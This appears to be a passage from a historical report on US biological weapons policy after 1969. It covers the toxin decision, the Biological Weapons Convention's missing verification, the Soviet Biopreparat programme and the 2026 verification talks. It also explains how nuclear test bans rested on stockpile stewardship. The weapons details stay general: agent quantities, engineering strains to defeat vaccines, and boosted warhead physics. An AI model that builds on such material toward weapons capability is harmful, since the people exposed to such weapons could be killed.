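Biological weapons therefore had low military value mainly for states with nuclear weapons. The staff noted that biological weapons were relatively cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, so the United States had good reason to hope that other governments would think them useless.

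*Biological warfare* argues that the renunciation sent poorer states a misleading message that germ weapons had no military use, which might discourage them from acquiring an inexpensive means of mass killing. This was a real benefit to Washington, but it does not follow that officials invented their low assessment of the weapons for foreign readers. They made the same assessment to each other in top secret papers, and the staff's summary of the case for and against each option does not mention discouraging other countries. The message was probably a welcome effect of a judgement that officials had already reached.

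Mauroni disagrees with the judgement itself. He argues that chemical and biological weapons gave both superpowers a credible deterrent and a step between conventional and nuclear war, and he criticises people who dismiss them. His argument is stronger for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because a commander could use nerve gas on a battlefield and see results the same day. DuBridge himself told the council that resorting to chemical weapons would be better than resorting to nuclear ones. A biological reply that took a month to organise and take effect would hardly provide such an intermediate step.

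### Whether low value caused the decision

The evidence that biological weapons' low military value helped cause the renunciation is unusually complete. Officials judged the weapons to be of low value before the decision and gave this as a reason for it. At the same meeting, the government refused to give up weapons it valued more, keeping its nerve gas, its chemical stocks in Germany, and its right to use tear gas and herbicides.

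But low value does not explain why Nixon acted in 1969. Nuclear arms had made the weapons redundant years earlier, yet several presidents had kept them. Giving them up also saved little money. Laird later planned to cut the biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, a trivial sum for the Pentagon. And a renunciation brings no promise of restraint from anybody else. In the condition for accepting a ban, s and c were therefore both small, so the United States would have kept even a weapon worth very little unless giving it up brought some political gain.

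That gain came from public criticism, which had prompted Laird's request in April and which the Vietnam War had intensified. Pressure also came from abroad. The Soviet Union had proposed a ban on chemical and biological weapons at the United Nations, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador there, warned Kissinger that the delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the government had no settled position.

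Revulsion alone, however, would not have led Nixon to renounce biological weapons but keep chemical ones. Several of the scandals that Mauroni lists from the period involved chemicals, including the use of tear gas in Vietnam, the dumping of chemical munitions at sea, and the sheep deaths near the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Giving the critics what they wanted would have meant giving up chemical weapons too. The public may have found disease more horrifying than gas, so the comparison is imperfect. But the officials who wanted to keep chemical weapons argued that they were useful in war, and nobody involved in the decision could convincingly argue the same for biological weapons.

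Laird also concluded from this difference that giving up biological weapons, which the United States did not need, might make chemical weapons easier to defend politically. He complained at the meeting that people who opposed biological warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare, and he feared that the United States was "on the verge of losing" its chemical capability. Biological weapons were easy to give up because they had little military value, and Laird had a reason to give them up because he wanted to protect the more valuable chemical weapons. The plan did not work very well. Mauroni notes that Congress continued to treat the two subjects as one, and that the modernisation of chemical weapons suffered.

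The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki on 17 November, the day before the council met. A gesture of restraint might have improved relations at the talks, and Nixon called his decision "an initiative toward peace". But the evidence that he meant to help the talks is mostly the timing. They come up only once in the minutes, when Nixon recalls how officials had briefed Congress about them.

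There is better evidence that Nixon wanted the credit at home. He told the council that public relations were very important and asked for a positive statement that would serve as an example of leadership. Wampler cites the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which says that Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff after the announcement. Nixon wanted him to stress that President Johnson could not have achieved this, and thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about". Yet neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. They seem to have regarded it as a useful success rather than a great sacrifice.

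The programme also had few defenders, partly because the weapons had little military value and no commander's plans included them. The Army ran the laboratories and the factory, but no other department defended them, and the Joint Chiefs soon stopped doing so. Nixon could therefore gain politically from the renunciation without a fight inside his own government. He did expect opposition from the armed services committees of Congress, so he invited selected members to breakfast at the White House before he spoke to the press.

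### The toxin decision

Nixon's November announcement did not say whether it covered toxins, an omission that tested these motives. Toxins are poisons made by living organisms, such as the botulinum toxin produced by bacteria. They poison people as chemicals do and cannot reproduce or spread from person to person, but in 1969 the United States could make them only by biological means. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a separate study of toxins, National Security Study Memorandum 85.

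The study put the stock at less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins in bulk and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, enough for "only a token military capability". The United States also had some 23,000 old cartridges containing botulinum toxin, which the Pentagon was already planning to destroy.

The armed services nevertheless thought that toxins might become useful weapons. At a meeting on 29 January 1970, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, said that a small amount could cover a larger area than other chemicals and that toxins "may prove to be the best thing we have". He admitted that the services knew little about them, and gave this as a reason for not ruling them out. The Joint Chiefs showed this broader interest once they were in danger of losing the whole category. The previous December, a member of Kissinger's staff had reported that they considered only one toxin,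 an incapacitant, worth developing.

Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, was less impressed by toxins as weapons. He said botulinum was a poor weapon because troops could be immunised against it and sunlight broke toxins down. He thought shellfish poison was more dangerous, but nobody yet knew how to make it in quantity. Masks protected well against all the toxins.

Kissinger reasoned that because the United States had renounced the first use of chemical weapons, it could use toxins only in retaliation. An enemy who had used toxins first would already be wearing masks, so toxins would be a poor choice. McRae agreed, and thought a commander would do better with a nerve agent that also penetrated the skin.

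The government again had several options. It could develop and stockpile toxins made by any method, give up those made by bacteria but keep the right to synthesise others chemically, or limit itself to defensive research. Kissinger was not convinced that toxins were militarily useful, but he did not want to rule out all work on them. At the meeting he explored the second option. He worried that a complete ban would force the government to check every weapon in its chemical arsenal for a natural equivalent, and might reopen the argument about chemical warfare.

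The other officials were more concerned about the promise the president had made in November. McRae asked what would happen to the president's decision if biological laboratories now began working on toxins. Frank Shakespeare, the head of the government's overseas information agency, said this would undermine the entire effect of the announcement. The public would also have trouble accepting the middle option, which would forbid a poison made by bacteria but permit the identical substance made in a chemical plant. A State Department official said that toxins might be chemical in fact but were biological "in the public mind".

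The Pentagon was still divided in February. Laird's office supported research into chemical synthesis, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to produce toxins either from bacteria or by chemical synthesis. Nixon overruled both. The White House announced his policy on 14 February, and National Security Decision Memorandum 44 set it out on 20 February. The policy renounced the production, stockpiling and use of toxin weapons made by either method, and allowed research only for defence.

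Low military value explains the toxin decision less well than the earlier one. Nearly everyone agreed in November that biological weapons added little, but in February the armed services argued that toxins might turn out to be valuable, and Nixon gave them up anyway. His main gain was to keep the earlier renunciation believable. He gave up little in return, because the United States had no toxin arsenal of military importance and no factory to build one, and it kept nerve agents that could serve most of the same purposes. Nixon was willing to give up an uncertain future advantage for political reasons, but we can infer little from this about whether he would have given up a proven one.

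### The destruction of the stockpile

On 6 July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy all the biological agents, toxins and associated weapons. An attached inventory included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick and its production plant at Pine Bluff would pass to the health department. By 1971 the Pine Bluff plant was becoming a national centre for research on toxic substances. *Biological warfare* dates the destruction of the stockpile to the three years after the decision.

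These steps mattered because other governments would otherwise have found it hard to see that the policy had changed. Kissinger had asked in January whether another country could tell defensive research from offensive research. Vannoy thought not, unless its inspectors had fairly full access. McRae agreed that it would be difficult, but thought the absence of equipment such as spray tanks might be visible. Closing a factory and burning its products gave other governments better evidence than a description of what scientists intended. DuBridge had recommended publicising the destruction for the same reason.

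The Central Intelligence Agency kept a small store of toxins and germs despite Nixon's decision to destroy the stocks. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, examined the store in 1975. Wampler reports that it included 100 grams of anthrax. Richard Helms, who had directed the agency in 1969, testified that he had known of Nixon's decision. For years the agency had worked with Fort Detrick on poisons for assassinating foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, and nuclear weapons could not replace poisons in that work. Wampler thinks such disclosures fed Soviet suspicions that the United States had never really stopped its programme, at a time when the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its own.

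## The Biological Weapons Convention as biotechnology advanced

Nixon's renunciation bound only the United States, but a treaty followed within three years. Britain had proposed one in 1969 covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to ban biological and chemical weapons together, which would have delayed any agreement because governments that thought biological weapons useless still valued chemical ones. The Soviet Union dropped this demand in March 1971, and diplomats in Geneva completed the text that year. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The US Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974, along with the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed in 1925 but never ratified.

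Treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones let Nixon give up germ weapons while keeping nerve gas, and it also made the Biological Weapons Convention possible. A convention banning chemical weapons was not ready until 1993.

### What the convention bans

The Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons, but parties to the 1972 convention also promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire them. The convention bans any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden diseases. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a ton of the same strain would be illegal. The rule also covers organisms nobody has invented yet, so parties do not have to amend the convention when biology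 advances. It covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which settles the question American officials had argued over in early 1970.

The 1899 balloon declaration also covered future weapons, through the phrase "new methods of a similar nature", but it expired before aircraft had much military value. The Biological Weapons Convention has no expiry date. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but no party has ever done so.

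A drawback of the general-purpose criterion is that it depends on intention. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, so an inspector who finds one learns little about what its owner plans to do with it. The convention also does not ban research, so a party can study a dangerous organism for some time before anyone could call the work development, which the convention bans.

### Why the convention has no inspections

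The convention has no inspectors and no organisation to employ them. Parties promise to consult one another about problems, and a party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Britain's draft had gone slightly further by proposing that the United Nations investigate alleged uses of the weapons, but the final text left this out.

Throughout this period, the Soviet Union regarded inspections on its territory as licensed espionage and resisted them, including in talks on nuclear weapons. The United States might have pressed harder, but Tucker and Mahan (2009) argue in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that American negotiators had less reason to demand verification because their government had already renounced the weapons. The United States was destroying its arsenal anyway, so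 it could not offer to do so in exchange for inspections.

American officials also had less to fear from cheating, the k in the condition for accepting a ban, because they believed that biological weapons were of little use to anyone who risked nuclear retaliation. They could therefore accept a promise they could not check. Banning a weapon while its value is low has a hidden drawback, which would also apply to AI. Governments have little reason to pay for verification at the time when they could most easily agree on it.

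Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control depends on enough transparency, which national intelligence can sometimes provide without inspectors, but that weapons a state can develop in secret may need a formal verification system. Biological weapons are probably the clearest case, because a culture that fits in a freezer can be grown into a stockpile within weeks and is much harder to detect than a missile silo, which satellites can photograph.

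### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the day it opened for signature and became one of the three governments that keep its official documents. Within about two years it had started to build the largest biological weapons programme any state is known to have run.

The Soviet armed forces had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In 1972 and 1973, American researchers showed how to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. People who worked in the Soviet programme credit Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist who became vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with persuading Leonid Brezhnev's government that the technique would produce new kinds of weapon and that the country was falling behind. Ovchinnikov also had an interest in military money as a way to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed under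 Stalin and Khrushchev.

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs and also ran secret laboratories. Its scientists hoped to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics, got past existing vaccines, or produced symptoms that doctors would not recognise. If they succeeded, the medicines an enemy had stockpiled against these diseases would be useless.

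Most of what outsiders know about the scale of the Soviet programme comes from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, left for Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, reached the United States in 1992 and said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. He also said a plant he had once run at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make some 300 tons of anthrax agent in wartime. The American inventory of 1970 listed 220 pounds of anthrax, though that was a stockpile and Alibek's figure was a production capacity. Alibek made his name and part of his living from these disclosures, so his figures need some caution. But historians who have compared several witnesses agree that no other country's programme came close in staff, buildings or money.

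The accident at Sverdlovsk gave the outside world its best early evidence of a Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979, people in the city, now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980, but they could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger against germ weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible for some years.

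Meselson changed his mind after taking a team to the city in 1992. Tissue samples that Russian pathologists had hidden showed that the victims had breathed in the bacteria. The team interviewed families to find out where the victims had been, and plotted the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction recorded on a single day, 2 April. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that at least 66 people had died.

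In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party's chief at the time. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, a published speech, notes that he also admitted the Soviet Union had kept up its offensive programme throughout the Cold War. Yeltsin ordered an end to the work, and in September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits to suspect sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. Russian officials have since returned to denying that their country broke the convention.

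### Whether Moscow shared the American judgement

The main American argument against biological weapons was that nuclear weapons could do the same job better. That argument should have applied equally to the Soviet Union, which had plenty of nuclear weapons by 1972. Yet the Soviet government spent heavily on biological weapons for almost two decades, which suggests it did not consider them useless.

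Historians have few Soviet documents comparable to the American memoranda of 1969, so they have to infer Moscow's reasons from what the programme did and what its staff later said. Alibek described plans to put smallpox and plague on long-range missiles for use once a nuclear war had begun. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, could not establish what doctrine, if any, governed the weapons' use. The weapons may have mattered more to the scientists and ministries who received the money than to the generals who were meant to fire them.

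The two governments were also judging different weapons. American officials assessed the ones they had and, after 25 years of trials, found little use for them, whereas Ovchinnikov was promoting weapons that did not exist yet. When Rear Admiral Vannoy made a similar argument about toxins in January 1970, Nixon overruled him. Brezhnev's government decided to fund research to find out whether Ovchinnikov was right.

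Fear may also have contributed to the Soviet programme. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, reported that American counter-intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false claims that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. A Soviet official who believed this would have thought both sides were cheating. But fear cannot fully explain the Soviet programme, which kept growing for years while nobody found any American arsenal.

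The condition for accepting a ban assumes that a state that signs will give up the weapon. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could sign, take the political credit and keep the weapon, at some risk of exposure. It also didn't have to give up anything in return for American restraint, which Nixon had already granted. The weapon's low military value therefore helps explain why the United States joined the convention, but probably explains little about why the Soviet Union did.

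### American restraint under suspected cheating

The United States stayed in the convention after Sverdlovsk, which suggests that its restraint did not depend on Soviet restraint. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, and it spent more on vaccines, detectors and other defences. But it did not withdraw, and there is no evidence that it rebuilt an arsenal.

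The same administration treated chemical weapons differently. In December 1987 the United States began making new nerve-gas shells after an 18-year pause, partly in response to Soviet stocks. The comparison is imperfect because no treaty in force then banned making chemical weapons, whereas making new germ weapons would have meant breaking or leaving the convention. But officials had argued since 1969 that gas was useful in battle and germs were not, and the different treatment is what one would expect from that difference in military value.

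Soviet cheating did not make American germ weapons any more useful. They would have been a poor defence against Soviet ones, and the United States could still reply as General Wheeler had described, with massive conventional or nuclear force, whether the Soviet Union had a few pounds of anthrax or many tons. A Soviet arsenal did make vaccines and masks more valuable, but the convention allows those.

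Leaving the convention had also become harder for the United States. The armed forces had handed over their laboratories and factory, and would have had to start again. A 1990 law made it a crime to develop or possess biological weapons. No service had plans for them, and any president who revived the programme would have had to explain why the country needed a weapon it had publicly condemned.

American restraint is still weaker evidence than it seems. Until Pasechnik defected, Western intelligence had badly underestimated the Soviet programme, so for most of the period the United States was reacting to one suspicious outbreak and some satellite photographs. By the time it understood the programme's scale, the Soviet Union was about to collapse. The United States never had to decide whether to comply with the convention while knowing that a strong, hostile rival was producing thousands of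 tons of usable agent, and it never came to believe that it needed biological weapons itself.

The country lost little by this restraint, probably because it had nuclear weapons. Other states were less restrained when they had no nuclear weapons, or when such weapons were no help. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not ratified it, rushed to produce germ weapons after invading Kuwait in 1990. Rhodesia used biological agents against insurgents on a small scale in the late 1970s. South Africa, a party to the convention with a secret nuclear programme, began a project in 1981 that supplied poisons and germs for killing opponents of the government.

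### The rejected protocol and the biodefence projects

After the Soviet disclosures, the parties created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all of them, to add the verification the convention lacked. In March 1997, the group was still discussing how to structure a legally binding instrument (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). By 2001, its chairman had a full draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, allow visits to them, and accept investigations when another party accused them of a breach.

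In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that rewording could not fix it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that inspection visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. His first point was hard to refute, because a state could have disguised a Soviet-style programme as vaccine production. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier and more expensive. The talks ended without an agreed text.

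As civilian biotechnology grew, inspections could expose more secrets. In 1972 the main objection to inspection came from the Soviet Union, a closed state with secrets to keep. By 2001 the United States also had secrets to protect, in its world-leading biotechnology industry and its growing biodefence programme.

Some of those secrets came out six weeks later, when the *New York Times* described three American projects. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. The Pentagon also planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had engineered to defeat a vaccine. The government called all three defensive, and none of them produced an arsenal.

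The bomblet was the hardest to defend legally. The convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but not the weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes, which a separate clause bans. American lawyers could answer that a test model was not meant for hostile use. Either way, another government that found an American factory and a bomblet without any explanation would have had good reason to suspect an offensive programme, as Washington would have if it had made the same discovery abroad.

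The United States and Russia have continued to accuse each other of violating the convention. In its compliance reports for 2021 to 2024, the State Department judged that Russia and North Korea each had an offensive biological weapons programme, but it published little of the evidence. Russia denies the charge. In 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine, used the convention's complaint procedure, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The convention has no inspectors, so neither government can prove its accusation or clear itself.

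### The talks on verification in 2026

The convention now has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). The parties took up the subject again in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The working group's mandate covers "possible legally-binding measures" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The word "possible" was a compromise, and the parties still disagree about it four years later.

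Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, covered the working group's August 2026 session in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The group decides by consensus, so any one government can block its report. Guthrie writes that most delegations supported the draft and that Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, but on the opening day of this one the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The next day, the secretariat calculated that delegates had formally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text, and by the end of the week they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent.

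These percentages overstate how close the parties are to verification. The August text would create another working group, where governments would discuss what verification might cover and whether any arrangement could be binding. Delegates agreed on almost all of the list of topics for the group, but this agreement is provisional because a government may withdraw its acceptance of any paragraph if the report as a whole fails.

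Some of the remaining disputes are more about trade than weapons. Developing countries want access to biological materials and equipment, while exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales that might help someone build a weapon. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes controls on these transfers as deeply contested. It reports more progress on a proposal to create the convention's first body for advising the parties on scientific developments.

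The group's last session is set for 7–11 December 2026, and the parties are due to review the convention in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. CBW Events reports that some delegates already wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol, under which governments could work on investigating alleged use.

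Guthrie also points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the more successful ones, though it had some violators. These judgments are reasonable, but most governments had little use for the weapons, so the treaty may deserve less credit than Guthrie gives it.

### Whether newer biotechnology has raised the weapons' value

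Frederico Meyer of Brazil, the working group's chairman, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses never seen in nature. A team in California had announced such designs in 2025, for viruses that infect only bacteria. Meyer said these advances create new security problems as well as medical opportunities. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) lists AI-enabled risks, attacks on agriculture and attacks on military equipment among current biological threats.

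New methods can make a biological weapon more dangerous without making it more useful to an army. Several of the American objections of 1969 still apply. Genetic engineering can defeat a vaccine or a drug, and it may help an agent survive storage and sunlight. But it does much less to shorten the delay between infection and illness, and it can't change the weather, on which an attack depends. A contagious agent could still reach the attacker's own population, unless the attacker had secretly vaccinated its people, which would be hard to do. States with nuclear weapons also still have a substitute, which is the main reason biological weapons have little military value to them.

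Specialists disagree about how useful biological weapons would be to a state without nuclear weapons. In *The Role of Biological Weapons in International Politics* (2002), the political scientist Susan Martin argued that they could give weaker states a strategic deterrent. Gregory Koblentz, in *Pathogens as Weapons* (2003), thought them badly suited to deterrence, because a state has to reveal a weapon to deter with it, and an enemy that knows the agent can prepare a vaccine or a treatment. For ordinary agents, Koblentz's argument is more convincing than Martin's. It would be weaker for an engineered agent with no existing treatment, since the owner would lose less by revealing it.

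Others see the remaining use for biological weapons mainly in secret operations. The features that made germs unattractive to American planners help an assassin or a saboteur, because the victim falls ill later, the illness may look natural, and investigators may never identify the attacker. Nuclear weapons are no substitute for such operations. A recent allegation fits this view. In October 2026 Britain told the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban that Russia had "highly likely" killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs, according to FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Russia denies it. Toxins fall under both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, but the poisoning of one man does not show whether they would be effective in battle.

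Terrorists have no nuclear weapons to fall back on and no front line to hold, and they may not care that a biological agent is slow or unpredictable. Their main obstacle has been a lack of skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain and hurt nobody. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 contained a far better preparation, and the FBI concluded that an Army biodefence scientist had made them.

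AI tools and cheaper laboratory methods probably help people who lack expertise the most. A programme like the Soviet one, which employed thousands of specialists, would gain speed more than access to expertise. It is still uncertain how much practical help the tools give a novice in the laboratory, because growing, drying and spreading an agent takes manual skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

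A government might decide that it needs biological weapons, as Moscow did in the 1970s. Vladimir Putin wrote in a 2012 newspaper article that future weapons based on new principles, including genetic ones, would be comparable in effect to nuclear weapons but more "acceptable" politically and militarily. He may have meant weapons that he expected Russia's rivals to build. But his comparison contradicts the assumption behind American restraint since 1969, that a state with nuclear weapons has no military reason to want biological ones.

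## How simulation made a nuclear test ban acceptable

The United States could give up germ weapons because it had nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute. The states that hold nuclear weapons have never agreed to give them up, but they have restricted test explosions. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. In 1996 the United States, Britain, Russia, France and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban test explosions of any size but has never entered into force. American leaders accepted the CTBT because they expected to keep old warheads working with computer simulation and laboratory experiments.

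### What test explosions were for

A modern warhead explodes in two stages, called the primary and the secondary. In the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell until a chain reaction starts. The heat causes a little hydrogen gas inside the shell to fuse, and neutrons from the fusion split much more of the plutonium, which designers call boosting. X-rays from the primary then ignite the secondary, which releases most of the energy. If the gas doesn't fuse properly, the primary may be too weak to ignite the secondary, so arguments about testing were often about whether boosting would still work.

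Designers used tests mainly to develop new warheads. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) counts about 70,000 American warheads of more than 70 types during the Cold War, and at its height the United States exploded roughly one a week in Nevada. Tests also exposed faults in existing designs and helped engineers judge whether a warhead would survive an enemy's defences.

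Nuclear tests gave only limited confidence in old warheads. In Physics Today (2026), Stewart Prager and Denisse Córdova Carrizales quote George Miller, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, as saying that there were never enough tests, over the full range of conditions, to certify a weapon. Slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012) add that the armed forces usually replaced a warhead within 10 to 15 years, so nobody studied how warheads aged. A government that stopped designing new warheads would lose its main reason to test, but it would have to keep its old warheads longer than their designers had planned.

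### The 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere

American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s spread radioactive fallout and provoked protests around the world. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy pressed for a ban on all tests, but negotiators in Moscow in July 1963 could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions. They settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

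The Joint Chiefs of Staff feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and lead the country to relax its guard. *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Medalia, 2009) reports that they made their support conditional on four safeguards, programmes a government promises at home to make a ban acceptable to its military and laboratories. They wanted aggressive underground testing, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy gave these assurances in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The letter helped win over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

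Testing increased after the treaty. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 602 tests worldwide up to the end of 1963 and 1,446 from 1964 to 1996, or about 32 a year before and 44 a year after. The United States carried out 349 tests in the first period and 683 in the second, all of the later ones underground. France and China did not join the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

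Nobody knew in 1963 how well underground testing would replace testing in the open air, but it turned out to be a very good substitute. In 1971 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, credited the tests since 1963 with making the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles far more effective against defended targets. As confidence in underground testing grew, the government lost interest in atmospheric testing. In 1976 President Ford relaxed the requirement to be ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress stopped funding that readiness.

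### The moratorium and the fifteen proposed tests

President Carter came close to agreeing to a complete ban in the late 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) reports that he pulled back after hearing arguments that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally stopped testing in August 1985, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

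The end of the Cold War removed much of the need for new warheads. According to Jeanloz's *Science‐Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2000), the United States decided under the first President Bush that it needed no new designs. Soviet testing was ending too, partly because of protests in Kazakhstan, where an underground test had leaked radioactive material in 1989. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991, and France suspended its tests in April 1992.

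Congress then imposed a moratorium on American tests. An amendment sponsored by Senators Hatfield, Exon and Mitchell suspended tests for nine months and banned them after September 1996, unless another country was still testing. Between those periods, it allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems, including three for Britain, which used the American site. Bush reluctantly signed the law on 2 October 1992. The last American test had taken place on 23 September, according to *Nuclear Testing Chronology*.

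The best account of what followed is *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* by the physicist von Hippel (2019), who took part. In spring 1993 the weapons laboratories asked President Clinton's new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15 tests: six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons, and she astonished her staff by saying she needed to learn more before signing. She called a meeting with the laboratories and invited four outsiders: von Hippel, the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, the physicist Sidney Drell, and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert.

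The laboratories wanted the tests so they could try a less sensitive chemical explosive in the Navy's missile warheads, check each type of warhead in the stockpile, develop warheads that would be easier to manufacture, and fill gaps in their understanding of the physics. Von Hippel and Kidder doubted that these reasons met the law's conditions. The law allowed safety tests only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The only new feature proposed was the less sensitive explosive, which the Navy had refused because it could make warheads heavier and reduce the missiles' range. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, yet the laboratories did not appear to have specific doubts about any weapon.

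Drell and Schlesinger favoured testing on political grounds. Drell thought the laboratory directors would not support a test ban treaty in the Senate unless they got their tests first. Schlesinger wanted Britain to be able to test, and argued that if it could, the United States might as well test too.

O'Leary was unconvinced. Von Hippel recalls that Al Narath, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. Von Hippel opposed testing and was writing 26 years later, so his wording may not be reliable, but what happened to the budget is consistent with his account.

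The secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all opposed O'Leary, but Clinton sided with her. In a radio address on 3 July 1993, he said the weapons were safe and reliable. He said more tests might bring some improvements but would undercut American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. He extended the moratorium and promised to explore other ways of maintaining confidence in the arsenal.

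When von Hippel joined the White House staff that September, he found Robert Bell of the National Security Council insisting that the budget office allot at least $3.6 billion a year to the Energy Department's weapons programme. The laboratories were to have great freedom in how they spent it.

Clinton had also warned in July that he would prepare to resume testing if another country broke the moratorium. China tested on 5 October, but the United States did not resume testing.

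### How stockpile stewardship works

Victor Reis became the Energy Department's head of defence programmes in August 1993 and set out to replace testing (Spivey, 2020, *The architect of stockpile stewardship*). He led a small team from the three laboratories, which developed a plan called stockpile stewardship. They would understand the physics of a warhead well enough to find and correct faults without exploding it, and would tell the president if this stopped being possible. Congress wrote the programme into law that year.

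The central tool is a computer program that simulates the explosion. Scientists simulate a design that the United States has already tested and compare the results with what instruments recorded during the test. If the two disagree, something in the physics or the data is wrong. Once the program reproduces old tests well, scientists can change the inputs to represent aged plutonium or a replacement part and calculate whether the warhead should still work.

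They compare the result with the performance margin, the difference between the lowest yield they expect from a primary and the lowest yield needed to make the weapon work. For example, suppose that a primary has to produce 5 kilotons, equivalent to 5,000 tons of TNT, and that designers expect at least 7. Its margin is 2 kilotons. If ageing takes away 1, the weapon should still work, but with half the margin. Engineers can restore some of it by adding boost gas or by replacing the gas more often, because its tritium decays. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones are secret.)

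In 1993 computers were far too slow for these simulations. Reis and colleagues wanted machines 10,000 times faster than the best of the day within ten years, before the last designers with test experience retired. This meant improving about twice as fast as the computer industry expected. The laboratories worked with manufacturers on machines that divide a calculation among many processors, and they met the target.

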